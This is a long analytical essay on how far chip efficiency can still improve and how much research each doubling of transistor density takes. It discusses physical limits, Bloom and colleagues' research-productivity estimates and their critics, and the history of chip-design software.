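This is about 6.5 orders of magnitude, which the note's headline figure rounds down to six. The starting point overstates the efficiency of current chips, since an H100 performs only about 3 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule. The end point is even more optimistic, because ten erasures per operation leave no energy for wires, control circuits or protection against errors. Protection against errors alone would remove one or two orders of magnitude. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits of this kind "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

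The ceiling could also be higher. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that discard information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy than the limit. Markov describes superconducting circuits that achieved this at about 4 kelvin, but they apparently did not scale. Reversible logic would also not reduce the energy used by wires and the circuits that boost their signals, which accounted for 30% to 60% of the energy used in conventional chips when Markov wrote.

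### How long the distance might take

The performance per dollar of AI chips has recently grown by about 49% a year. If chips covered six orders of magnitude at that rate, they would need about 35 years:

*ln(1,000,000) / ln(1.49) = 13.8 / 0.399 ≈ 34.6 years*

This calculation combines a distance measured per joule with a rate measured per dollar. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, gives a rate per joule. At that rate, the same distance would take 41 years to cover.

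*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, sets a ceiling of 10²³ operations a year per dollar, up from about 10¹⁸ for each dollar spent on an H100. This 100,000-fold gain relies on the same CMOS estimate, but it is much larger than the remaining gain in CMOS energy efficiency because chips themselves could become much cheaper. In 2023, the electricity to run an H100 for five years cost about a tenth as much as the chip. The ceiling treats electricity as the limiting cost and assumes that its price falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

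| Estimate | Room for improvement | Growth rate | Years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS limit, Ho and colleagues | 207-fold per joule | 40% | 16 |
| Price ceiling, *GATE* | 100,000-fold per dollar | 49% | 29 |
| Landauer limit, Forethought | 1,000,000-fold per joule | 40% | 41 |

Every row assumes a constant growth rate, but even the 49% figure averages over very uneven growth. Progress may also slow as the easier improvements run out. Suppose the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year, falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude that remain. Starting from 49% a year, the first three of six orders would take 24 years instead of 17, and 90% of the six orders would take 80 years instead of 31. Growth could instead speed up if computers took over much of the research.

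### New transistor structures and stacked layers

The fin-shaped transistor shows how large the gain from a new structure can be. By Ho and colleagues' figures, 80 billion of the older flat transistors would leak about 520 watts, most of an H100's power budget, while the same number of fin transistors would leak about 0.01 watts. This was a one-time gain, since eliminating the remaining leakage would save almost nothing.

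Designers are also running out of ways to change the transistor's geometry. The gate covers one side of the channel in a flat transistor, three in a fin transistor, and every side in a gate-all-around transistor, one of the new structures listed in *Recent Advances on Multivalued Logic Gates*. A one-time change can still let transistors keep shrinking for a while, and Markov expected fins to extend this by several generations.

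Stacking layers of circuits or memory can save energy by shortening the path between processor and memory. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while fetching a 16-bit number from ordinary memory takes about 80.

Engineers can keep stacking layers, but each doubling takes twice as many new layers as the one before. Ten doublings from a single layer would require 1,024 layers. Unlike shrinking, stacking also adds manufacturing steps for every layer. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that each extra layer of stacked memory costs more and is slower, because defects accumulate and the wires get longer. If each layer had a 98% chance of working, a stack of 8 would work 85% of the time and a stack of 32 only 52%.

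### Specialised circuits

Specialised circuits, which helped GPUs keep improving, have brought large gains in other fields too. Markov cites a 100-fold speed-up in simulations of biological molecules and a 500-fold gain in the efficiency of video decoding. Such chips are expensive to design, and many cannot adapt when a better algorithm appears.

Most of this gain comes only once for each application. The H100 already specialises in AI arithmetic, and if its overhead is about tenfold, removing all of it would yield roughly another tenfold gain. Memory may prevent even that. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* explains that the wait for data remains even when specialisation makes the arithmetic take almost no time. Designers can specialise chips for other applications, but each needs a new design and enough customers to pay for it.

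### Software and architecture

In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues expect later gains to come from software, algorithms and hardware architecture, which they call the "Top" of computing. The "Bottom" is semiconductor physics and manufacturing. For decades, programmers could write code that was easy to produce but slow to run, because faster chips would make up for it. These inefficiencies multiply. MIT CSAIL's *If transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* explains that a program passing through twenty layers of reused code, each 80% efficient, runs nearly 100 times slower than it could.

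The paper's main example is a short program that multiplies two tables of numbers. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, translating it from Python, a convenient but slow programming language, into C made it 47 times faster. Dividing the work among processor cores and using instructions that handle several numbers at once brought the total speedup to 62,806 times. In a similar exercise, the final version reached about 42% of the processor's peak speed, so further tuning could make it at most 2.4 times faster on the same chip.

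AI developers have already captured much of this gain. GPU clusters reach 45% to 55% of their theoretical performance on AI models, according to *Photons = Tokens*, so better use of the same hardware could at most roughly double their output. Better algorithms have more scope because they can reduce the number of operations. A language model uses about 10¹² operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word), and the Landauer limit does not set a minimum for that number.

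Tuning a program yields a one-time gain. Researchers can improve algorithms repeatedly, though not on a schedule. Leiserson and colleagues expect gains at the Top to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. Streamlining hardware also has diminishing returns, because designers eventually run out of unnecessary circuitry to remove.

### Limits as forecasts

Engineers have often misjudged which limits would stop them. Markov gives the example of optical diffraction, which seemed to prevent 193-nanometre lasers from printing features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers got around this by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right, and used the same lasers down to the "14 nm" generation. An industry roadmap was too optimistic in predicting 10 GHz processors for the "45 nm" generation, which ran at 3 to 4 GHz. *Beyond Moore's technologies*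 quotes Bob Colwell, a former Intel chip architect, who expected Moore's law to end in 2020 at "7 nm". Manufacturers have since reached "2 nm", although with smaller gains in density.

The Landauer limit is firmer than these because it does not depend on any particular technology. Under this limit, irreversible computers may have about twenty doublings of energy efficiency left, while the CMOS estimate leaves fewer than eight for present transistors. Neither calculation includes the engineers, factories or years that a doubling would take. Koomey sees room for improvement both in smaller switches and at the Top, but argues that using that room will require changes in organisation and business models as well as technology.

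## How much research each doubling takes

Chips can improve further before they reach physical limits, but how fast they do depends on how much research each improvement takes. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that the research effort behind each doubling of chip density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The same data imply that each doubling of research effort still yielded about five doublings of density. Returns to research in the chip industry have fallen a long way but remain high compared with other industries.

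### Counting the researchers

The estimate starts with the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment from around the world. It covers Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, but also companies that are less well known today than they once were, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Omitting such companies would have understated research in the 1970s and exaggerated the later rise. Intel, which dominates the recent figures, accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also did research on other products, so Bloom and colleagues used these companies' US patents to estimate how much of their R&D concerned semiconductors.

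The number of "effective researchers" is research spending divided by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. Dividing by wages instead of consumer prices keeps pay rises from being counted as extra research. A laboratory that employed 100 people throughout a 40-year period would spend more and more, even after inflation, because graduate pay rises with the economy.

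The 18-fold rise in research effort over 43 years averages 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues assume that transistor counts grew by a steady 35% a year, which implies that research productivity fell at the same 6.8% rate, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, transistor counts in 2014 would have been growing 18 times as fast as in 1971.

### Five doublings for one

Economists often describe such a pattern with an equation that Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, introduced in 1995:

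*growth rate = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)*

Here A is the level of the technology, in this case transistor density, S is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. The exponent λ measures how much growth rises when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much growth. λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work.

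Growth can stay steady only if the increase in research effort exactly offsets the increase in difficulty. With effort growing by 6.8% a year and density by 35%, this means:

*λ × 0.068 = β × 0.35, so β/λ ≈ 0.19*

The returns parameter, r, is the inverse of this ratio:

*r = λ/β = 0.35/0.068 ≈ 5*

Research effort grows 6.8% a year, so it doubles about every ten years, and density doubles five times in that period. Cumulative effort, the sum of all research so far, also doubles about every ten years, because the running total of something that has long grown exponentially grows at the same rate. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r by cumulative effort because a technology builds on all the work that has gone into it. If a company doubles its research staff overnight, its chips do not immediately improve.

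A value of 5 is compatible with diminishing returns, because each doubling of density still takes about 15% more research than the one before. Over about 21 doublings, the research needed per doubling grows by a factor of 18.

Research productivity falls much faster in most of the economy than in chips. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.4 for the United States as a whole, compared with 0.2 for chips. They measure economy-wide progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. At these values, each doubling of the technology level cuts research productivity by about 90% in the whole economy and about 13% in chips. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites an r of about 0.32 for the US economy and gives 0.25 as the median of its own estimates.

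Research productivity nevertheless fell faster per year in chips (6.8%) than in the whole economy (5.3%). The chip industry achieved a doubling every two years, whereas total factor productivity, growing at about 1.5% a year, takes more than 40 years to double. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for computing grew so fast that it was worthwhile for companies to keep adding researchers despite the falling returns.

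### How much the count matters

The value of r depends on how much of each company's R&D is counted. This is hard to decide for a company like Intel, where semiconductors fell from 75% of patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. A "narrow" count multiplies each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that are for semiconductors. A "broad" count includes all the R&D of specialist chip firms and makes this adjustment only for conglomerates. Some versions also give half weight to conglomerates and to newer firms that concentrate on memory or on chips for cars and televisions. The last column below divides 35% by the yearly fall in productivity.

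| R&D included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Fall in productivity per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Narrow, some firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| Broad, some firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Intel and AMD, narrow | 352-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The last two rows mostly reflect Intel's growth from a small start-up into the industry's largest company. They are poor estimates of total research effort, because much of the work behind Moore's law in 1971 took place outside Intel. The other rows give values of r between about 4.6 and 7.3, but this range may be too narrow. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated that effort had grown 75-fold, or about 10% a year, which would make r about 3.5.

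Duplicated work affects the results less. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.75 reduces the annual fall in research productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%. It also reduces β in the same proportion, so r does not change.

### If research effort stopped growing

An r of 5 means that progress would slow gradually if the industry stopped adding researchers. Suppose research effort stays fixed from some year on and λ is 1. The growth rate after t years is then:

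*growth rate = 0.35/(1 + 0.068t)*

| Years after the freeze | Growth rate | Doubling time | Total gain in density | Gain if growth had stayed at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 2.0 years | – | – |
| 10 | 21% | 3.3 years | 14-fold | 33-fold |
| 20 | 15% | 4.7 years | 83-fold | 1,100-fold |
| 30 | 12% | 6.0 years | 300-fold | 36,000-fold |

After 30 years, density has doubled about eight times instead of fifteen. If researchers duplicate some of each other's work, a freeze slows growth less, because the researchers the industry does not hire would have added less. With λ at 0.75, growth falls to 23% after ten years and 14% after thirty.

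If growth in research effort slows but doesn't stop, density growth eventually settles at r times the growth rate of effort. With an r of 5 and a research workforce that grows by 1% a year, density would grow by 5% a year and double about every 14 years.

The 2000s provide a rough test of this calculation. The industry's R&D spending, adjusted for inflation, levelled off around 2000 and began to rise again in 2010, according to Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*. The equation implies that growth in transistor counts should have fallen to about 21% a year by the end of that decade, but the counts kept doubling about every two years. One likely reason is the delay between research and production. Researchers demonstrated the principle of extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on current chips, in the mid-1980s, but manufacturers began using it in volume only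 around 2019. The equation doesn't include this delay, so it is more reliable over several decades than over one.

### Whether steady exponential growth is the right baseline

The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, objects to the comparison because he finds it odd to treat constant exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had gone through about 25 doublings since the early 1970s, so the next one would add more than 30 million times as much density as the first. DeLong would not be surprised if that took 25 times as many researchers, the figure in the version of the study he quoted.

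Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number. Real inventions could be of either kind. A circuit design that needs 10% less area raises density by 11% whatever the size of the transistors, while other improvements may add a smaller percentage as chips become denser.

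They also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing the definition of an idea from case to case. For chips, an idea is a percentage improvement, but for medicine it is a fixed number of years added to life expectancy, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. If economists always choose a unit that makes past progress look steady, measured research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

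Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit. They chose exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. They argue that if a technology improves linearly while research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth is clearly getting harder to achieve.

The criticism weakens the claim that ideas in general are becoming harder to find, but it has little effect on the chip estimate, because Moore's law is about doublings. Whether the number of transistors on a chip will keep doubling every two years depends on how much research each doubling takes, regardless of how many ideas went into it.

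### Doubts about the research count

Guzey and colleagues also question the 18-fold figure, and show that four assumptions together would reverse it. Using the narrow count reduces the increase to 8-fold. If half of today's semiconductor research concerns other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the increase falls to 4-fold. If the most talented engineers have also moved to software companies, and the average chip researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas, no increase remains. Finally, if ageing and bureaucratic companies make research twice as hard, the underlying task has become twice as easy since 1971.

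They present this as a robustness test and consider it implausible that research effort per doubling really stayed constant. The steps also differ in quality. Bloom and colleagues had already published the narrow count, but the second and third steps rest on assumed numbers. The fourth gives a possible reason for lower productivity, but productivity is still lower. A chip company that needs twice as many researchers because of its own bureaucracy still has to pay them. The reason matters for the future, though, because a company can reform its management more easily than it can make smaller transistors simple to build.

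The blog Nintil looked for this kind of inefficiency in the company data. Between 1996 and 2015, Intel increased its R&D spending 6.7-fold and AMD only 2.4-fold. Yet between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors improved about 6-fold on a common speed test, while Intel's improved 1.5-fold. The comparison overstates AMD's research efficiency because AMD pays TSMC to make the chips it designs, and much of the research behind them appears in other companies' accounts.

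Nintil therefore recounted using only TSMC and the companies that supply manufacturing equipment, which leaves out Intel and all chip designers. Their R&D spending rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015 while the wage measure roughly doubled, so the number of effective researchers rose 8.1-fold. The narrow estimate is a similar increase, but over 43 years instead of 20, so the decline is much steeper in Nintil's count. Nintil concludes that the original result stands, because the two totals are close. Its figures imply that effort grew by more than 10% a year and that r was about 3.3. Part of this growth came from TSMC taking over work that other manufacturers used to do themselves, which raises TSMC's spending but not necessarily the industry's.

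The evidence on talent is better, though it covers the whole US economy. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Over that period, the share of the workforce in research roughly tripled, mainly because many more people went to university. Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. Researchers who moved to other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests people on the edge of a research career are less able than the average researcher.

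They argue that this part of the decline is temporary. As research expands, it draws in less able people, but average ability stops falling once the research share of the workforce stops rising. Correcting for this effect nearly doubles the long-run economic growth that standard models predict.

If average ability also halved in the chip industry, the 18-fold rise in effort would equal only a 9-fold rise at constant ability, and r would be nearly 7. This probably overcorrects, because Bloom and colleagues measure effort by spending, and less able researchers usually earn less, so each one already adds less to the total. The spending measure only partly adjusts for ability, because they divide spending by the average graduate wage, which the growth in student numbers may also have held down. They got similar results when they divided by economic output per person instead.

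Later evidence from patents is consistent with falling ability but does not prove it. In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare inventors in the first ten years of their careers. Those who received their first patent in the 2010s collected over 40% fewer citations than those who received their first in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. The later inventors may be less able, but they may also need longer to learn what earlier generations discovered.

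Another problem is that Bloom and colleagues divide all R&D spending by wages, although some of it pays for equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies research on AI software, instead weights the growth of each input by its share of spending, so that growth in spending equals growth in effort plus the average rise in input prices. Suppose a chip company's R&D spending grows by 10% a year, half of it goes on staff whose pay rises by 4%, and the other half goes on equipment whose price does not change. Research effort then grows by 8% a year, but dividing all spending by wages would give only 6%. Bloom and colleagues have therefore understated the increase in effort if research equipment has become cheaper relative to staff, and overstated it if equipment prices have risen faster than wages.

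### Density, performance and patents

The blog Soft Machines argues that transistor counts are the wrong measure of output because users care about computing power. It uses processor performance instead, which grew by only 9% a year between 2011 and 2014. On this measure, the R&D needed for each doubling of performance rose by about 18% a year after inflation, or twofold roughly every four years. The blog calls this trend "Eroom's law" ("Moore" backwards), a name an analyst coined for falling research productivity in the drug industry.

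Intel spent $12 billion on R&D in 2015. A doubling takes eight years at 9% growth, so at that rate of spending, one more would cost Intel nearly $100 billion. Soft Machines puts the projected cost at more than $100 billion.

These figures cover general-purpose processors and leave out most of the gains from GPUs. Davidson and colleagues estimate an r of about 5 for price-performance, the same as for density. Their estimate counts all research inputs. If human work makes up 60% of those inputs, they reason, doubling human work alone doubles price-performance about three times. They expect r to fall as researchers use up the easier improvements.

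Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) question whether research is becoming less productive at all. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of R&D has risen, but that firms' growth has declined after accounting for patents.

*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk article that discusses an earlier version of this work, reports that the average firm's patents per R&D dollar have risen 50% since 1977, though the data vary too much to be sure that they rose at all. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. According to the article, markets are responsible for the weak economic results because innovative firms now find it harder to win customers from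 less productive ones.

That explanation does not fit the chip data well. Bloom and colleagues measure chip progress by the transistor counts of processors that companies sold, so inventions that never reached the market cannot account for an 18-fold rise in effort per doubling. The patent results could still hold for chip companies. A company may file more patents per dollar than before while each patent adds less to density, in which case a doubling takes more patents and more research.

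### Estimates after 2014

The main estimate ends in 2014 and Nintil's in 2015. Since then, transistor counts have grown more slowly. The analysis of Wikipedia's microprocessor list gave a doubling time of 2.44 years for its later half, or growth of 28% a year. If research effort has kept growing by 6.8% a year, r would now be about 4.2. This figure is rough because the list is unreliable for measuring changes in growth, and the growth of effort since 2014 is an assumption.

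A lower value appears in *GATE*, the economic model of AI automation, which uses the same kind of equation for the number of computations a dollar buys. It gives wide ranges for both exponents, along with single values of 0.14 for λ and 0.0769 for β, which make r about 1.8. Because λ is so low, the growth rate depends little on the size of the research effort in any one year. Doubling investment raises the growth rate by only 10%, and cutting investment has a correspondingly small effect.

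Values of r from about 2 to 7 therefore have some support. The lower end comes from a modelling assumption and the higher end from a narrow count of R&D. For density over the period with the best data, about 5 remains the most reasonable single figure. However, it is an average over four decades in which transistors were much further from their physical limits than they are now.

### Learning from production

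All these calculations assume that research causes the progress. Wright's law offers a different explanation, in which costs fall because manufacturers gain experience by making more. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In general form, the law is:

*cost = a × X^(−w)*

Here X is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and w measures how quickly the manufacturer learns. In a chip factory, for example, engineers find the causes of defects as they process more wafers, so a larger share of the chips works and each working chip costs less.

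Wright's law can produce the same exponential trend as Moore's law if production grows exponentially. If cumulative production of transistors grows by 70% a year and w is 0.5, the cost per transistor falls by 35% a year, with both rates continuously compounded. Cost then forms a straight line against time when the cost axis is logarithmic, and against cumulative production when both axes are. Researchers cannot tell from the data whether time, research or experience is responsible, because all three increase together.

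Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested the two laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production data for 62 technologies, including memory chips, solar panels and many chemicals. For each technology, they fitted several formulas to the data up to a given year and compared the forecasts with what happened afterwards, repeating the test from many different years. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, but a steady exponential decline in cost over time, as in Moore's law, did almost as well.

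The two laws nearly tied because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, as in the example above. Their forecasts differ only when production growth changes. If cumulative transistor production grew by 35% a year instead of 70%, Moore's law would still imply a 35% yearly fall in cost, while Wright's law would imply 17.5%.

Even if Wright's law clearly fit the data best, that would not prove that experience lowers costs. Cheaper chips attract more buyers, so falling costs increase production. Sales also pay for research, so a company with growing production usually has a growing R&D budget.

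If manufacturing experience produced part of the progress, research alone achieved fewer than five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. Freezing research would then do less harm than the calculation above implies, if production kept growing. A fall in demand for chips would do more harm, because it would reduce both experience and the money for research. However, Wright's law applies most directly to cost, and experience with one chip generation does not by itself provide the new transistor structures and printing methods that the next one needs.

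### Factory costs and the number of manufacturers

The count of research effort leaves out the cost of new factories, which manufacturers also have to pay. According to Rock's law, a rule of thumb named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Costs have risen more slowly in recent decades. An advanced factory cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s, and in 2024 TSMC put the cost of three factories in Arizona at more than $65 billion, or over $20 billion each. That is a doubling every six or seven years. New factories also tend to be larger, so the cost per wafer of capacity has risen less than the cost of a whole factory.

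A company has to spend these sums before it sells any chips, so only companies with very large sales can recover them. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made chips at the most advanced generation. Soft Machines counts four at the "10 nm" generation: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries then gave up its work on "7 nm", and the other three were still the only companies at the frontier when production of "2 nm" chips began in 2025.

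Soft Machines took this concentration as an early sign that companies would soon stop investing because the returns would no longer justify the R&D. That has not happened so far. Manufacturers have moved from "7 nm" to "2 nm", and demand for AI chips has brought in far more money than the industry could have counted on when GlobalFoundries withdrew.

Industry concentration has mixed effects on research productivity. Three companies duplicate less work than twenty, so each dollar of R&D may achieve more. But they try fewer approaches, and if one of them withdrew, the industry would lose a large part of its manufacturing research at once. The three remaining companies depend increasingly on the same few customers, whose AI spending now pays for much of the research behind the next chip generation.

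## What computer-aided design contributed in the past

The 18-fold rise in research effort happened while computers were taking over much of chip design. Without that help, engineers could not have designed chips as large as manufacturers learned to make. No one knows how much the software sped up progress. The best-known estimate is a 300-fold saving in design cost, but more of that estimated saving comes from reusing and copying circuits than from new software.

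### From drawing transistors to writing code

Early chip designers drew layouts at drafting tables and cut the mask patterns by hand out of rubylith, a red plastic film (*From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity*, Electronic Design, 2002). Computers first took over the drafting. By 1966, IBM engineers could enter a circuit on a graphical display, and software checked it for errors and converted it into mask patterns (*Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*, Computer History Museum).

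The fullest account of the later steps is *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (2016), by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and two other engineers who worked on Intel's tools. It covers the years when Intel's processors grew from 2,300 transistors in 1971 to 3.1 million in 1993. They argue that Intel could not have hired engineers at that rate. Whenever a task became too laborious, engineers wrote software for it, usually to check the work at first and to do the work itself much later.

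Circuit simulation replaced pencil-and-paper calculations. A program derived from SPICE, which came from the University of California, Berkeley, computed how voltages in a circuit change over time. It could handle a few hundred transistors, enough for part of a chip but not for a whole processor.

Engineers needed a coarser model to simulate whole processors. In 1978 they described the logic of one Intel chip in an ordinary programming language, an early example of register-transfer level (RTL) code. The program computed only the values at the end of each clock phase and ignored the delays in between, so it ran much faster than a circuit simulation. Engineers could find logic errors by running the model instead of tracing signals by hand.

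Chip designers had to make sure that every signal arrived in time. On the 80286 processor of 1982, they found most of the slow paths only after manufacture. They slowed the clock until the chip worked, then sped it up again and lengthened single clock pulses to locate the failing circuit. Static timing analysis replaced this search with software that adds up the delays along each path before the chip is made.

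Automatic layout arrived with the 386, which had 275,000 transistors. Before then, draftsmen placed and connected the shapes by hand. Software now arranged standard gates in rows and wired them together for much of the control logic, the irregular circuits that direct the rest of a processor. The software used simulated annealing, which tries many small rearrangements. At first it accepts some that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre result, and later it accepts fewer of them. Draftsmen could then concentrate on the circuits where density and speed mattered most.

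The 486 had more than four times as many transistors as the 386, and Intel reused less of the earlier design. Intel considered a larger team, but its managers doubted they could afford, find, train and manage many more people than the 100 or so who designed the 486. Before the 486, engineers had translated RTL code by hand into diagrams of gates and transistors. New software generated the gates for the control logic directly from the code and passed them to the layout tools.

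This automation worked only because engineers accepted restrictions on how they designed circuits. In the 1970s, they chose the size of each transistor individually and used tricks to make circuits denser. Intel's first logic simulator failed because it could not represent those tricks. CMOS transistors made the tricks less valuable, so engineers lost less by using standard gates. Gelsinger and colleagues credit the gain in productivity to CMOS, a formal language for RTL code and the generating software, and argue that none of them would have been enough alone. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain came from the software, even within one company.

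### Checking and reusing designs

Intel's engineers still drew the Pentium's arithmetic circuits by hand. To check that a drawing matched the RTL code, they had previously written test inputs and simulated both versions, but the tests missed some errors. For the Pentium, a new program extracted the logic from the drawing and compared it mathematically with the code. This covered every possible input without simulation, and engineers no longer had to write tests for that step.

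Such a comparison cannot reveal an error in the RTL code itself. Another method, model checking, tests whether a stated property holds in every state that a model of the circuit can reach. But engineers have to state the right properties, and the number of possible states doubles with each added one-bit storage cell, so 20 cells have more than a million. Simulation of RTL code therefore remained Intel's main way to check a whole processor, and used more than 80% of the computing resources.

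Circuit generators save engineers from rewriting a circuit for each new use. An engineer writes a program that produces a family of related circuits, for example with different amounts of memory. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites Chisel, a language for such programs from 2012, and a team that used this approach to complete eleven tape-outs in five years. Wang does not treat this as a measured speed-up, because nobody ran the same projects without generators. A check on one circuit in a family does not automatically apply to the others. Larger chips depended less on generators than on the earlier tools, because a company can also reuse a fixed block or license one from a supplier.

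### Correcting the patterns on masks

When the features on a chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, the image blurs. Corners become round and the ends of lines shrink. Software predicts the printed shape, compares it with the intended one, and adjusts the mask until the two are close enough. Engineers did not need this correction when features were much larger than the wavelength, so the software was mainly used for a new task rather than to replace existing work.

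Nobody could do this work by hand for a modern chip. In *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997), Seitz shows a one-page plot of a square a quarter of a millimetre on each side, and calculates that a whole chip of that time would fill 6,400 such pages. Software can also reduce costs. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (ITRS, 2011), part of the chip industry's joint plan, predicts that simulation will prevent expensive overcorrection and identify the cheapest mask that prints the required pattern.

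Mask correction contributed to Moore's law more directly than simulation, layout and checking did, because it lets factories make smaller transistors. The other tools help engineers use the transistors that a factory can make. Mask correction let manufacturers keep using 193-nanometre lasers well past their apparent diffraction limit.

### Designing each processor on the last

Intel also provides a literal example of processors being used to design their successors. The 386 team had used an IBM mainframe, but late in the 486 project Intel began moving its engineers to workstations. The team was keen to design the 486 on machines with 386 processors, and the Pentium on machines with 486s. Intel's engineers also wrote NetBatch, a program that spread simulations across the company's workstations around the world, using those in other time zones while their owners slept. Gelsinger and colleagues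 describe the productivity gain from extra computing power since the 1990s as very significant, but give no figure.

The computing needed for chip design has also grown. Intel (2024) reports that its engineers need significantly more computing capacity for each new generation of chips. According to Intel's *Data Center Strategy*, capacity requirements across the company's data centres grow by 30% to 40% a year, doubling every 2.1 to 2.6 years, which is close to the pace of Moore's law. If design needs grow at a similar rate, much of the gain from faster computers goes into keeping up with larger chips, and only the rest can reduce the work per chip.

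Computers were a modest part of the cost of chip design. In 2013 Intel was spending several hundred million dollars a year on chip design and several tens of millions on servers, according to EnterpriseTech's *Inside Intel's 610K Core EDA System* (2013). Making those servers much cheaper would have saved Intel only around a tenth of its design budget, unless engineers also used the cheaper computing to save their own time.

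### The predicted design productivity gap

In the 1990s the industry feared that factories would soon be able to make chips too complex for engineers to design. Spencer and Seitz give growth rates of about 60% a year for chip complexity and 20% for design productivity. *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (Foster, 2013) quotes a 1997 warning from SEMATECH, an industry research consortium, that gave rates of 40% and 20%. Over ten years, the first pair of rates implies an 18-fold shortfall in design capacity, and the second implies less than a 5-fold shortfall.

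Companies nevertheless kept designing larger chips. Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis* attributes this to better software and a market in ready-made circuit blocks. ITRS's 2011 edition gives another reason, which is that designers filled the extra space with memory and more cores of the same kind. An engineer can design one core and copy it many times, so the number of transistors per engineer rises even if the tools don't improve.

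Part of the work moved to programmers, who had to write software for those cores. The ITRS estimated that demand for software was doubling every ten months, while productivity in writing hardware-dependent software doubled only every five years.

### The 300-fold saving in ITRS's cost model

ITRS began to estimate the value of design technology in ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (2001). The model behind the estimate is simple:

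*design cost = (gates in the chip / gates per engineer-year) × yearly cost of an engineer with tools*

A gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation, and ITRS counts each gate as four transistors. Its example for 2001 is a 3-million-gate chip for a handheld organiser. In 1990, an engineer cost $181,568, including overheads, and the engineer's software cost another $99,301. ITRS assumes that these costs grew by 5% and 3.9% a year respectively, which brings the total to about $460,000 in 2001.

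Designing the chip takes 33 engineer-years and costs about $15 million at the productivity estimated for 2001, 91,000 gates per engineer-year. At the 1990 level of 4,000 gates, it would take 750 engineer-years and cost $342 million. For a consumer chip with 48.9 million gates in 2011, the corresponding costs are $25.7 million and $7.7 billion.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* compares the $7.7 billion with an actual cost of about $40 million, but the $40 million includes $14.1 million for software development, while the $7.7 billion covers only hardware. Comparing hardware costs alone gives a ratio of 300, which is 1.2 million gates per engineer-year divided by 4,000. The saving therefore adds no evidence beyond the productivity estimates, which ITRS commissioned from the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest.

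| Year | Change in design method | Productivity multiplied by | Gates per engineer-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | – | 4,000 |
| 1993 | Automatic layout by the design team itself | 1.4 | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who take a block all the way from RTL to layout | 1.6 | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 4.4 | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 1.4 | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Integrated tools from RTL to layout | 1.6 | 91,000 |
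| 2003 | Integrated tools for checking RTL | 1.4 | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Modelling at a level above RTL | 1.6 | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 3.0 | 600,000 |
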